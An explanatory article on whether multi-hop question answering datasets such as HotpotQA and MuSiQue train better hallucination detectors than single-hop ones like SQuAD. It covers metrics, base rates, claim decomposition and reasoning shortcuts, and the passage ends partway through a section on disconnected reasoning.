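# Why multi-hop question answering datasets might train better hallucination detectors than single-hop ones

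## What hallucination detectors do, and what single-hop and multi-hop questions are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it has any basis. Many applications therefore give the model evidence along with the request, such as a news article to summarise or passages found by a search (retrieval-augmented generation). This makes models invent less, but they still add details that are absent from the evidence and sometimes contradict it. A hallucination detector is a second program that flags such output so that a person or another system can deal with it.

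Most detectors need training on thousands of labelled examples. Question answering datasets are a convenient source because each question comes with a correct answer and usually with text that supports it. Some datasets contain single-hop questions, which can be answered from one passage. Others contain multi-hop questions, which require the reader to combine information from two or more passages. At least two research groups have built detectors on the idea that multi-hop questions make better training material.

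### Unsupported and untrue

Hallucination here means output that the given evidence does not support. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a claim as grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. Otherwise the claim is ungrounded, whether the document contradicts it or just doesn't confirm it.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards, but the business record in its prompt has no entry about payment. The restaurant may well take cards, but *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) still counts the sentence as a hallucination, because models make many mistakes when they fill in details from memory and developers usually instruct them to keep to the references. It also tags such spans as possibly true, so that anyone with a looser standard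 can remove them. Conversely, a summary that repeats an error in its source is supported even though it is false.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen detection methods, defines a hallucination differently, as a response that does not match the truthful answer, regardless of what evidence the model was given.

### Three kinds of detector

The strongest detector in *MiniCheck* (2024) is a text classifier that takes a document and a claim, usually one sentence, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "supported". The classifier has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which is small by current standards. When there are several documents, it scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score, so a claim passes only if at least one document supports it on its own. A claim that depends on two documents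 together would fail unless someone combined them first. The design allows for that, but *MiniCheck* found no need for it in the data it studied.

A language model fine-tuned to judge is bigger and slower, but it can output more than a single number. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on pairs of evidence and response to write out the exact parts of the response that the evidence didn't support. In *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind on multi-hop questions.

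A probe detects hallucinations from a language model's internal numbers instead of from text. While the model answers a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Researchers record these lists for many questions, label each answer good or bad, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the numbers. Probes can't be used on models available only through a company's interface, because researchers can't read their hidden states. The labels also tend to mean something different from those used for detectors that read text. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare each response with reference answers, so a probe trained on those labels predicts whether an answer is factually wrong, and predicts whether it is unsupported only to the extent that unsupported answers are also wrong.

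Some detection methods need no labelled examples. For instance, one method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. The choice of training questions cannot affect such methods, so the argument for multi-hop training data does not apply to them.

### One passage or several

A hop is one inference that draws on one piece of evidence, so a single-hop question can be answered from a single passage. Shan and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, a well-known reading comprehension dataset, in which a passage about Swiss foreign policy is paired with the question "When was Switzerland's policy of neutrality internationally recognized?" The answer is in one sentence of the passage, which describes the policy as "internationally recognised at the Congress of Vienna in 1815". The question and that sentence share most of their words, so a reader who didn't know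 what neutrality is could still answer correctly.

A multi-hop question requires joining two or more pieces of evidence, often with the answer to one step needed for the next. One example, from the MuSiQue dataset, is "Who was in charge in the city where Ismail Keleş was born?" Answering it requires two passages. One is a short biography of İsmail Keleş, a Turkish sport shooter born in Ankara in 1988. The other is about Melih Gökçek, metropolitan mayor of Ankara from 1994. The reader must first find Keleş's birthplace (Ankara) and then find who was in charge there (Melih Gökçek). The Gökçek passage also names Mansur Yavaş, who ran against him for mayor in 2014, so it contains a wrong answer that fits the topic.

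### Four datasets

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight each answer in it. In a sample of 192 questions, 13.6% required combining several sentences, always from the same paragraph. Every question in the original dataset was meant to have an answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added over 50,000 questions that resemble the answerable ones but have no answer in the paragraph.

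Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searching for web pages and Wikipedia articles and keeping those that contained the answer string. A document can contain the answer without supporting it. In the samples they checked, the documents supported the answer for 75 to 80% of questions. In training data for a detector, a correct answer paired with one of the remaining documents would be wrongly labelled "supported".

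The term "single-hop" fits TriviaQA a little loosely, because 40% of the questions that Joshi and colleagues examined with Wikipedia evidence needed information from more than one sentence. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) still group TriviaQA with SQuAD because they consider a few neighbouring sentences in one paragraph enough to answer most of its questions.

Yang and colleagues tried to do better with their own dataset, HotpotQA. They showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. Many of the resulting questions require the reader to identify a bridge entity first. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, you first have to work out that he is Thom Yorke. Other questions compare two things, such as whether two bands come from the same country. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied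 on. Some workers still wrote single-hop questions. Yang and colleagues put 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into a separate "easy" group but kept them in the default training set, where they make up a fifth of the total.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chained together single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and filtered the chains to remove shortcuts (cues that give away the right answer without the intended reasoning). Crowdworkers then phrased each chain as one question. The resulting dataset has 16,899 two-hop questions, 5,910 three-hop questions and 2,005 four-hop questions. A second version, MuSiQue-Full, adds a contrast question for each one, with identical wording but a context that lacks information needed for one of the steps, so the question has no supported answer.

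| Dataset | Questions | Hops | Text supplied with each question | Evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 107,785 | one | 1 paragraph | the answer's position in the paragraph |
| TriviaQA | 95,956 | mostly one | about 6 documents, averaging 2,895 words | none |
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | mostly two | 2 supporting paragraphs and 8 distractors | supporting sentences |
| MuSiQue (answerable) | 24,814 | two to four | 20 paragraphs, of which 2 to 4 are supporting | supporting paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |

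A distractor is a passage that resembles the supporting evidence but does not support the answer. Trivedi and colleagues chose distractors for MuSiQue that are hard to spot. SQuAD and MuSiQue therefore differ in the number of hops, the length of the context (one paragraph against twenty) and the presence of distractors. If a detector trained on MuSiQue does better than one trained on SQuAD, the number of hops is only one possible explanation.

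### From questions to training examples

A question, its evidence and the correct answer need only a change of format to become a supported example. A small classifier takes a statement as input, so Lei and colleagues use a language model to combine the question and answer into a single statement. The Keleş item would become something like "Melih Gökçek was in charge in the city where İsmail Keleş was born."

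Negative examples, the ones labelled unsupported, take more effort to create. One method is to change the answer. Shan and colleagues ask GPT-4o for a subtly different answer that the evidence does not support. The new answer can use a name from the evidence, so Mansur Yavaş could replace Gökçek.

The other method keeps the answer and removes evidence. If we delete Keleş's birthplace from his biography, the statement about Gökçek remains true. The context still includes Gökçek's passage, with his name and office, but nothing links the sport shooter to Ankara, so the correct label becomes "unsupported". Trivedi and colleagues remove more for their contrast questions. They pick one step and make sure that its answer appears nowhere in the context. If they picked the birthplace step here, they would have to remove every paragraph that mentions Ankara, including Gökçek's, and a detector might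 then reject the answer simply because his name is missing.

One can alter single-hop data in the same way, by replacing 1815 with another year or cutting the sentence about the Congress of Vienna. The unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues added to SQuAD would also work if someone attached a plausible answer to each. Missing-evidence examples are common in multi-hop training sets but not unique to them.

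### Test sets

To build RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six language models and hired annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text in the 17,790 responses. Two annotators labelled each response independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. The inputs cover three tasks: answering everyday questions using three retrieved passages each, describing restaurants and bars from structured records ("data-to-text"), and summarizing news.

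In the corpus, 43.1% of responses contain at least one hallucination. This share, known as the base rate, is 29.1% for question answering, 68.6% for data-to-text, 30.9% for summaries of articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and 27.6% for summaries of more recent news. It also depends heavily on which model wrote the response. The rate is about 14% for GPT-4 and 66% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Niu and colleagues set aside 150 inputs per task for testing, which makes 2,700 responses.

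LLM-AggreFact pools existing collections of documents and claims with human labels. It started with ten collections, and its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists eleven because the maintainers added RAGTruth. Good results on RAGTruth and on LLM-AggreFact are therefore not fully independent. According to *MiniCheck*, which introduced the benchmark, some items require combining several sentences, but the original ten collections do not require evidence that is far apart or in different documents. A detector could do well on those ten with little ability to combine passages.

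Most of the hallucinations in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) are artificial. The dataset has 10,000 items each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For each item, ChatGPT wrote two false versions of the correct output, and the researchers kept the one ChatGPT rated more plausible. A further 5,000 items are real ChatGPT responses to general requests. Human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of these, using criteria that included both factual errors and unverifiable content.

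The questions in HaluEval's question answering part come from the training set of HotpotQA, so they are mostly multi-hop, although the test looks like general question answering. One typical item asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, with "Conservative" as the right answer and "Labour Party" as the false one. A detector trained on HotpotQA would be tested on questions similar to those in its training data, and possibly on the same ones, so a high score would be weak evidence that it works on other kinds of data.

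### Scores and base rates

Suppose a detector checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are hallucinations. It flags 16 of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 supported outputs.

- Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinations: 16 out of 24, or 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 73%. If either is low, F1 is low.
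- Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on hallucinations (80%) and the accuracy on supported outputs (72 out of 80, or 90%), which gives 85%.

Precision depends on the test set as well as the detector. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of supported outputs that the detector wrongly flags, then precision equals *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The table below shows how precision changes with the base rate for a detector with *r* at 80% and *f* at 10%.

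| Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 43% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 73% | 85% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | 86% | 85% |

RAGTruth shows the effect. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to find hallucinations and measured a precision of 18.8% on question answering and 65.1% on data-to-text. Recall was high on both, at 84.4% and 95.5%. Hallucinations were much more common in the data-to-text responses, so precision could have been higher there even if the model was no better at telling good restaurant descriptions from bad ones.

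Recall alone can mislead even more, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, while its precision equals the base rate and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Comparing a RAGTruth result with that baseline requires the base rate of the test portion, and the published scores give an upper limit for it. No detector can flag more outputs than there are, so the base rate cannot exceed any detector's precision divided by its recall. The GPT-3.5 prompt had 37.1% precision and 92.3% recall over the whole test portion, so the base rate there is at most about 40%, slightly below the 43.1% of the full corpus.

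All of these measures assume a fixed threshold for flagging, but AUROC, the main measure in OpenHalDet, does not. It is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random supported output. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two supported outputs score 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an expected AUROC of 0.5. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC does not change merely because hallucinations become rarer or more common.

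Shan and colleagues hypothesise that a detector trained on multi-hop questions will recognise unsupported output better than one trained on single-hop questions. They reason that multi-hop examples force the detector to check each inference against the evidence, while single-hop examples let it rely on matching words in one passage.

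## Why multi-hop training should teach a detector to check every step

Shan and colleagues base this hypothesis on four features of multi-hop datasets such as MuSiQue:

- No single passage establishes the answer, so a detector cannot safely approve it after finding one matching sentence.
- Each step depends on the one before, so a gap anywhere in the chain leaves the answer unsupported.
- The context includes distractors, and a detector that goes by shared words will sometimes rely on the wrong passage.
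- Answerable questions have matching contrast questions. A detector that goes by how plausible the answer sounds gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

A question is multi-hop when answering it takes dependent steps across separate passages. Distractors and contrast questions can be added to single-hop data too. If the SQuAD paragraph on Swiss neutrality were surrounded by nineteen paragraphs about other neutral countries, the question would still take one hop. So if a detector trained on MuSiQue succeeds because of distractors or missing evidence, single-hop data with the same additions should work about as well.

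The evidence Shan and colleagues cite for these two features comes from question answering. Bhuiya and colleagues (2024) found that convincing distractors cut language models' F1 on a multi-hop task by up to 45%. Ji and colleagues (2022) raised exact-match accuracy by 2.14 points by training on pairs of nearly identical questions, one answerable and one not. Neither result is about detectors, whose job is easier in one respect. A question answering system has to pick Melih Gökçek's name out of twenty paragraphs, which is hard without knowing that Keleş was born in Ankara. A detector receives the name with the question, so it can look up Gökçek, read that he was a mayor and approve the answer without reading Keleş's biography. Whether training discourages this shortcut depends on the negative examples.

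### A detector that checks only one hop

An answer that rests on *k* hops is supported only if the evidence supports every hop, so one unsupported hop makes it a hallucination. In logic, this is a conjunction, *S* = *h*₁ ∧ *h*₂ ∧ … ∧ *h*ₖ. In the Keleş example, *k* is 2, *h*₁ is "Keleş was born in Ankara" and *h*₂ is "Gökçek was in charge in Ankara".

Now suppose that half the training examples are supported, and that each of the others has exactly one broken hop, chosen at random. A lazy detector checks one hop, always in the same position, and ignores the rest. It is right about all the supported examples. It is right about a negative example only if the broken hop happens to be the one it checks, which has probability 1/*k*. Its accuracy is therefore

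1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/*k* = 1/2 + 1/(2*k*).

| Hops | Accuracy when checking one fixed hop | Gain from each further hop checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none left to check |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 3 | 67% | 16.7 points |
| 4 | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

A detector that checks only one hop gets everything right on single-hop data, because there are no other hops to check. On questions with two or more hops it loses accuracy, so training can push it to check the others. On a dataset with MuSiQue's mixture of two-, three- and four-hop questions, its accuracy would be about 72%.

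However, longer chains reduce the gain from learning each additional check. A detector that checks *m* of the *k* hops scores 1/2 + *m*/(2*k*), so each extra check adds 1/(2*k*) to the score. A detector that already checks three hops of a four-hop question gains only 1/8 by learning to check the last one, compared with 1/4 for the last hop of a two-hop question.

A training set might contain four examples about Keleş. The passages support the answer in two of them, omit his birthplace in the third, and omit that Gökçek was mayor in the fourth. A detector that reads only the Gökçek passage classifies three of them correctly but wrongly accepts the one without the birthplace. It scores 75%, and to do better it has to read Keleş's biography.

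This works only if different negatives break different hops. Suppose instead that every negative replaces Gökçek with Mansur Yavaş. The Gökçek passage describes Yavaş as the man who ran against him, so that passage alone is enough to reject the answer. The lazy detector now scores 100% by checking only one of the two hops and ignoring where Keleş was born. After training, it would accept Gökçek's name even if the biography gave İzmir as the birthplace.

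A detector that checks only one hop scores 1/2 + *p*/2, where *p* is the share of negatives that break that hop, regardless of the total number of hops. If 80% of the negatives break the last hop, a detector that checks only that hop scores 90%, so checking all the others can add at most 10 points.

Lei and colleagues come close to the random case when they make negatives from HotpotQA by picking a random link in the chain and having a language model delete it from the document. Shan and colleagues change the answer instead, which may concentrate the breaks at the last hop. A changed answer can still test the whole chain, depending on where it comes from. If the context also described a mayor of İzmir and the negative example named that person, the context would confirm that the person was a mayor. The detector would need Keleş's birthplace to detect that the city was wrong.

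The arithmetic also assumes that a detector has no other way to tell the examples apart. It might spot a clumsy deletion, or it might not need the deleted text, because *REALHOP* (2026) found that models can still reach the answer to a multi-hop question after losing the evidence for one hop. Real errors also don't fall evenly along the chain. In *Omanic* (2026), a set of four-hop questions with an answer marked for each step, language models made more errors at later hops. A detector that mostly checks the end of the chain may therefore do better on real output than the table suggests.

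A more serious problem for the argument is that a conjunction doesn't have to be multi-hop. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a hallucination detection method, gives the example of a claim that Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of an expansion into healthcare. The claim has two parts, the purchases and the reason for them, and one paragraph could support both. If each negative example had one unsupported part, chosen at random, a detector that checked only the purchases would again score 75%, even on single-passage data. So the model gives a reason to train on claims with several parts that can fail separately, whether or not the evidence for those parts is in different passages.

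Multi-hop questions add claims that omit a fact needed to check them. For example, the claim that Gökçek was in charge in the city where Keleş was born doesn't include the city's name, Ankara. The detector has to find the city in one passage and use it to interpret another. Claims with several explicit parts don't train a detector to do this.

### The cost in false alarms

Checking every hop can make a detector flag more supported answers by mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5% of supported hops, and its mistakes at different hops are independent. It approves an answer only if it approves every hop, so it wrongly flags a supported answer with k hops with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one hop, 9.8% for two, 14.3% for three and 18.5% for four. To keep the rate at 5% over four hops, the detector would have to wrongly reject only about 1.3% of supported hops. If its mistakes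 tend to coincide, for example because one confusing passage affects several hops, the rate for multi-hop answers is lower than these figures, but it can't fall below the 5% rate for one hop.

Recall barely changes as the number of hops grows. Suppose a detector catches 80% of broken hops. It flags 83% of four-hop answers with one broken hop, because it sometimes misses the broken hop but wrongly flags one of the other three. If 20% of outputs are hallucinations, precision falls from 80% on single-hop answers to 53% on four-hop ones. We would therefore expect high recall and mediocre precision from a detector that checks each step, but a detector that simply flags too many answers would show the same pattern.

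Balanced training data hide part of the drawback of checking every hop, which is more false alarms. Suppose a detector never misses a broken hop when it checks one, has the same 5% false alarm rate per hop, and currently checks three hops out of four. Adding the fourth check catches another 21% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags another 4% of the supported answers. This clearly improves overall accuracy when there are equal numbers of each, but lowers it when fewer than one output in six is a hallucination. The extra check may still be worth having where a missed hallucination does much more harm than an unnecessary review.

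These figures apply only to answers with several hops, but Lei and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the claims language models write need just one hop.

### One verdict or a label for each step

Detectors usually learn from one label per example. If Keleş's birthplace is missing, the correct label is "unsupported", but the label doesn't show that the problem is in the biography. A detector that rejects the answer because it mistakenly concludes that Gökçek was never mayor is still scored as correct. One label is enough in principle, because when different hops break in different examples and there are no other cues, only a detector that checks every hop can be right every time. But the label is an indirect signal, and training on it reinforces any pattern that happens to correlate with it. The short explanations that Shan and colleagues include with their labels may help, since they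 can identify the faulty part of an answer.

If each step were labeled, the same example would mark the claim that Keleş was born in Ankara as "unsupported" and the claim that Gökçek was in charge there as "supported". Training would then penalize the detector for a mistake on either step, even if its overall verdict was right.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton et al., 2024) introduced REVEAL, a test set with labels of this kind. Three language models wrote 1,002 step-by-step answers, containing 3,360 steps, to 704 questions, some of which were two-hop questions from MuSiQue. Annotators judged whether Wikipedia paragraphs supported each factual step and whether each inference followed from the steps before it. An answer's reasoning counts as correct only if every step is correct, as in the conjunction above.

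Wikipedia fully supported 43.8% of the factual steps, but only 22.7% of the answers had full support for every factual step. That is close to the 19% (0.438²) expected if steps failed independently, since answers contain about two factual steps on average. The models had written their answers before anyone retrieved the Wikipedia paragraphs, and many of the unsupported steps were still true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of them closely and found that 21 were factually correct.

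They also asked four language models to judge the answers in two ways. A model either gave one verdict on all the reasoning, or judged each step separately and rejected the reasoning if any step failed. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for correct reasoning and the F1 for incorrect reasoning.

| Model | Single verdict | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
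| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 | 18.7 |
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 | 14.5 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 | 12.9 |

Every model did better when it checked the reasoning step by step. However, about 80% of the answers contained faulty reasoning, which favours a procedure that rejects an answer after flagging a single error. Almost all of the improvement came from recognising incorrect reasoning. On correct reasoning, F1 stayed between 30% and 56% whichever method the models used. The models also had only a few examples in the prompt to guide them, so the experiment tests how to use a detector and provides little evidence about how to train one.

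One detector in REVEAL did have relevant training. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned this 11-billion-parameter model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one short text follows from another. It was the best at judging whether a paragraph supports a step, with a macro-F1 of 88.4, but the worst at judging whether an inference follows from earlier steps, with 47.3 against 77.6 for PaLM-2-L. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to more complex logic. This weakness is what one would expect from Shan and colleagues' argument, although the comparison did not include a detector of the same size trained on multi-hop examples.

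In REVEAL, the models never saw the evidence. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, came closer to retrieval-augmented generation by giving ten models the evidence and asking them to reason from it. The questions came from MuSiQue and three other datasets. The researchers picked 437 answers on which automatic judges tended to disagree, and human annotators labelled all 2,044 steps. Of the answers with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct result. The evidence may well support that result, so it could fairly be labelled "supported", but a detector trained on such labels would learn nothing about the unsupported step. Because the researchers selected difficult cases, the proportion could be quite different in ordinary output.

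Training on step labels seems to help. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 29,612 steps labeled by automatic judges. The F1 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 63.5 to 75.7 on steps from MuSiQue questions. The best model without this training, GPT-5.4, scored 80.5. But the researchers didn't train the same model on whole-answer labels for comparison. Some of the gain may also come from learning the error categories, which the other models had to learn from a long prompt.

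Another of their experiments compares the two kinds of feedback, though in models that answer questions. They used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-1.7B for correct final answers. Its answers improved, but its score for how well the evidence supported its steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a detector trained on step labels to the reward raised the step score to 74.6 and improved the answers a little more. The detector raised the step score by only 1 and 3 points in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The model that scored the steps had also helped to label the detector's training data, so the two may miss some of the same errors. Even so, the drop in the smallest model shows that rewarding correct answers can make the reasoning behind them worse.

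### Splitting an output into simple claims

If chains are hard to check, one could split the output into simple claims and check them one at a time. Each check would then take a single hop, so a detector trained on single-hop data would be good enough. Splitting also helps because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, when a detector judges a long claim all at once, strong evidence for two of its parts may outweigh a contradiction in the third.

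But splitting a statement can lose the links between its parts. Suppose we split the statement about Gökçek into "Keleş was born in a city" and "Gökçek was in charge in a city". The evidence supports both, and would do so even if Keleş came from İzmir. A useful split would be "Keleş was born in Ankara" and "Gökçek was in charge in Ankara", but the statement doesn't mention Ankara. The splitter has to find the city in the evidence, which means doing the first hop instead of the detector.

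Better instructions solve only part of this. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the language model to identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it. That should preserve any stated relationship, but it can't supply a city that the sentence doesn't name. If the output spells out its steps, as in "Keleş was born in Ankara, where Gökçek was mayor", splitting works well and the objection to multi-hop training has some merit.

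Language models sometimes combine correct facts into a false account. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Llama-2-13B write a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure in American football. The biography described one man, born in 1936 like the swimmer and dead in 1970 like the footballer. Wikipedia supports each fact about one Hanley or the other, so FActScore, a measure that splits a text into facts and checks them separately, gives the biography 100%. Chiang and Lee wrote a stricter version that requires all the facts about one apparent person to match the same Wikipedia entry, and it gave scores 8% to 16% lower for models that mixed people up. They tested 500 names chosen for being ambiguous, so such mistakes are presumably rarer in everyday use.

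Splitting a text into separate facts can also lose the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini retell the same events in the wrong order, so that causes and effects were swapped. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, had an AUROC of 0.50 at telling these from the accurate summaries, no better than chance. The same model reached 0.64 when it judged each text as a whole, which is better but still too low for a reliable detector.

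These examples were built to make splitting fail. Results on more ordinary claims are mixed. *MiniCheck* split the claims in LLM-AggreFact into their component facts, usually two to four. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, and that of the paper's own best detector fell by 1.4. The other six detectors changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, and checking took two to four times as long. The sources in that benchmark rarely require a reader to join distant pieces of evidence, so it is not a hard test of whether splitting loses the links between facts.

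In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that splitting claims tends to help weak detectors and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, one splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, an older detector, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. The faults they found in the split claims included missing logical relationships, vague references, lost details and needless repetition.

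They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Simpler claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim adds another chance of splitting the text badly or failing to find evidence. To test this, they joined up to nine sentences from Bing Chat responses and split the result into different numbers of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

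The same accumulation of errors affects how to combine the scores. Strictly, the lowest score should decide the verdict, but Hu and colleagues avoided this rule because a single detector error could then cause a sound claim to be rejected. They used the harmonic mean instead. If three parts score 0.95 and a fourth scores 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.62, so the text passes even though one part scored low. The harmonic mean reduces false alarms by no longer requiring every part to be supported.

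Splitting also requires someone to find the right evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each. The task was to decide from news articles whether each rumour was true or false. Without splitting, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.564 (averaged over the two classes). F1 rose to 0.627 when the model was given the smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a correct human verdict. With the same verdicts but the full set of articles repeated after each claim, F1 was 0.587, too small a gain to rule out chance. With matched evidence and no verdicts, it was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting. F1 clearly improved only when annotators had already found the evidence for each part and judged whether the part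 was true, which is most of a detector's job.

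## Whether multi-hop questions really require every step

A multi-hop question trains a detector to check every hop only if skipping one leads to mistakes. Researchers have tested for shortcuts since 2019, mostly in question-answering models rather than detectors. They use two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of the model's answers that are identical to the reference. F1 here gives partial credit for shared words, so "President Barack Obama" scores 0.8 if the reference is "Barack Obama".

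### Answering from one paragraph

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately. For each one, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such probability. The model cannot combine information from two paragraphs, but its F1 was 67.1. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8, on a different set of test questions.

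One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in a paragraph about bonobos. However, only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so a reader can answer without using the paragraph about the reserve.

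People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions with one of the two supporting paragraphs missing and had an F1 of 82.1, compared with 87.4 for another group who saw all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both hops.
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 included more description than a reader needs. One asks about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, "an American industrialist" known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
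- 8 were single-hop questions to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Questions that compare two things were better tests of multi-step reasoning. The model did little better than chance on the 45% of these questions that clearly need both paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, used a model that scores each sentence separately and only has to find one that contains the answer. It found one for 57% of HotpotQA questions and 88% of SQuAD questions. Part of the difference is that HotpotQA has more sentences to choose from. Picking a sentence at random works 5% of the time on HotpotQA and 22% on SQuAD.

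Another of their experiments is closer to what a detector does. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine names picked at random from the paragraphs. A model that saw the question and the ten options, but not the paragraphs, chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that could also read the paragraphs. One likely reason is that many random names are the wrong kind of thing, such as a person when the question asks for a city. A detector also receives a ready-made answer, so if its negative examples use random names, it can learn to reject them without reading the evidence. A closer substitute, such as Mansur Yavaş for Melih Gökçek, is harder to reject that way.

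### Training with misleading paragraphs

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that a reader could answer 26 of 50 bridge questions without the first hop, and they tried to prevent this by adding misleading paragraphs. To make each one, they copied the paragraph containing the answer, replaced the answer with something similar, and changed the name that links the paragraph to the rest of the evidence.

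One question, for instance, depends on the fact that the singer Sachin Warrier once worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which is headquartered in Mumbai. The altered copy describes a company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in Delhi. Mumbai is still the correct answer, but a reader who only looks for a company's headquarters now finds two. The misleading paragraphs replaced existing distractors, so the context still had ten paragraphs.

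The table shows how often a standard model of the time gave exactly the right answer. Some versions also learned to pick out the supporting sentences that HotpotQA marks.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Test with misleading paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary questions, supporting sentences marked | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Misleading paragraphs added | 41.6% | 37.7% |
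| Misleading paragraphs added, supporting sentences marked | 45.1% | 44.7% |

All four versions trained on questions with the same number of hops, but their scores on the harder test differ by up to 18 points. Better distractors and evidence labels can therefore make a large difference by themselves.

The models may not have learned to connect paragraphs. Min and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their single-paragraph model, choosing the distractors it scored as most likely to contain the answer. Its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, then rose to 60.1 after training on such distractors, although the model still couldn't combine two paragraphs. It must have learned another way to pick the right paragraph. A detector could do the same, so improving on difficult distractors doesn't prove that it checks every hop.

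### A test for disconnected reasoning

A weak model that does well shows that shortcuts exist, but a stronger model might not use them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, developed a test that works on any question answering model. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, it has three steps:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
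2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and do the same.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence.

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without ever having both pieces of evidence together. "Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" calls this disconnected reasoning and gives the example of a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. If only one paragraph gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out that the Cold War started in 1947.

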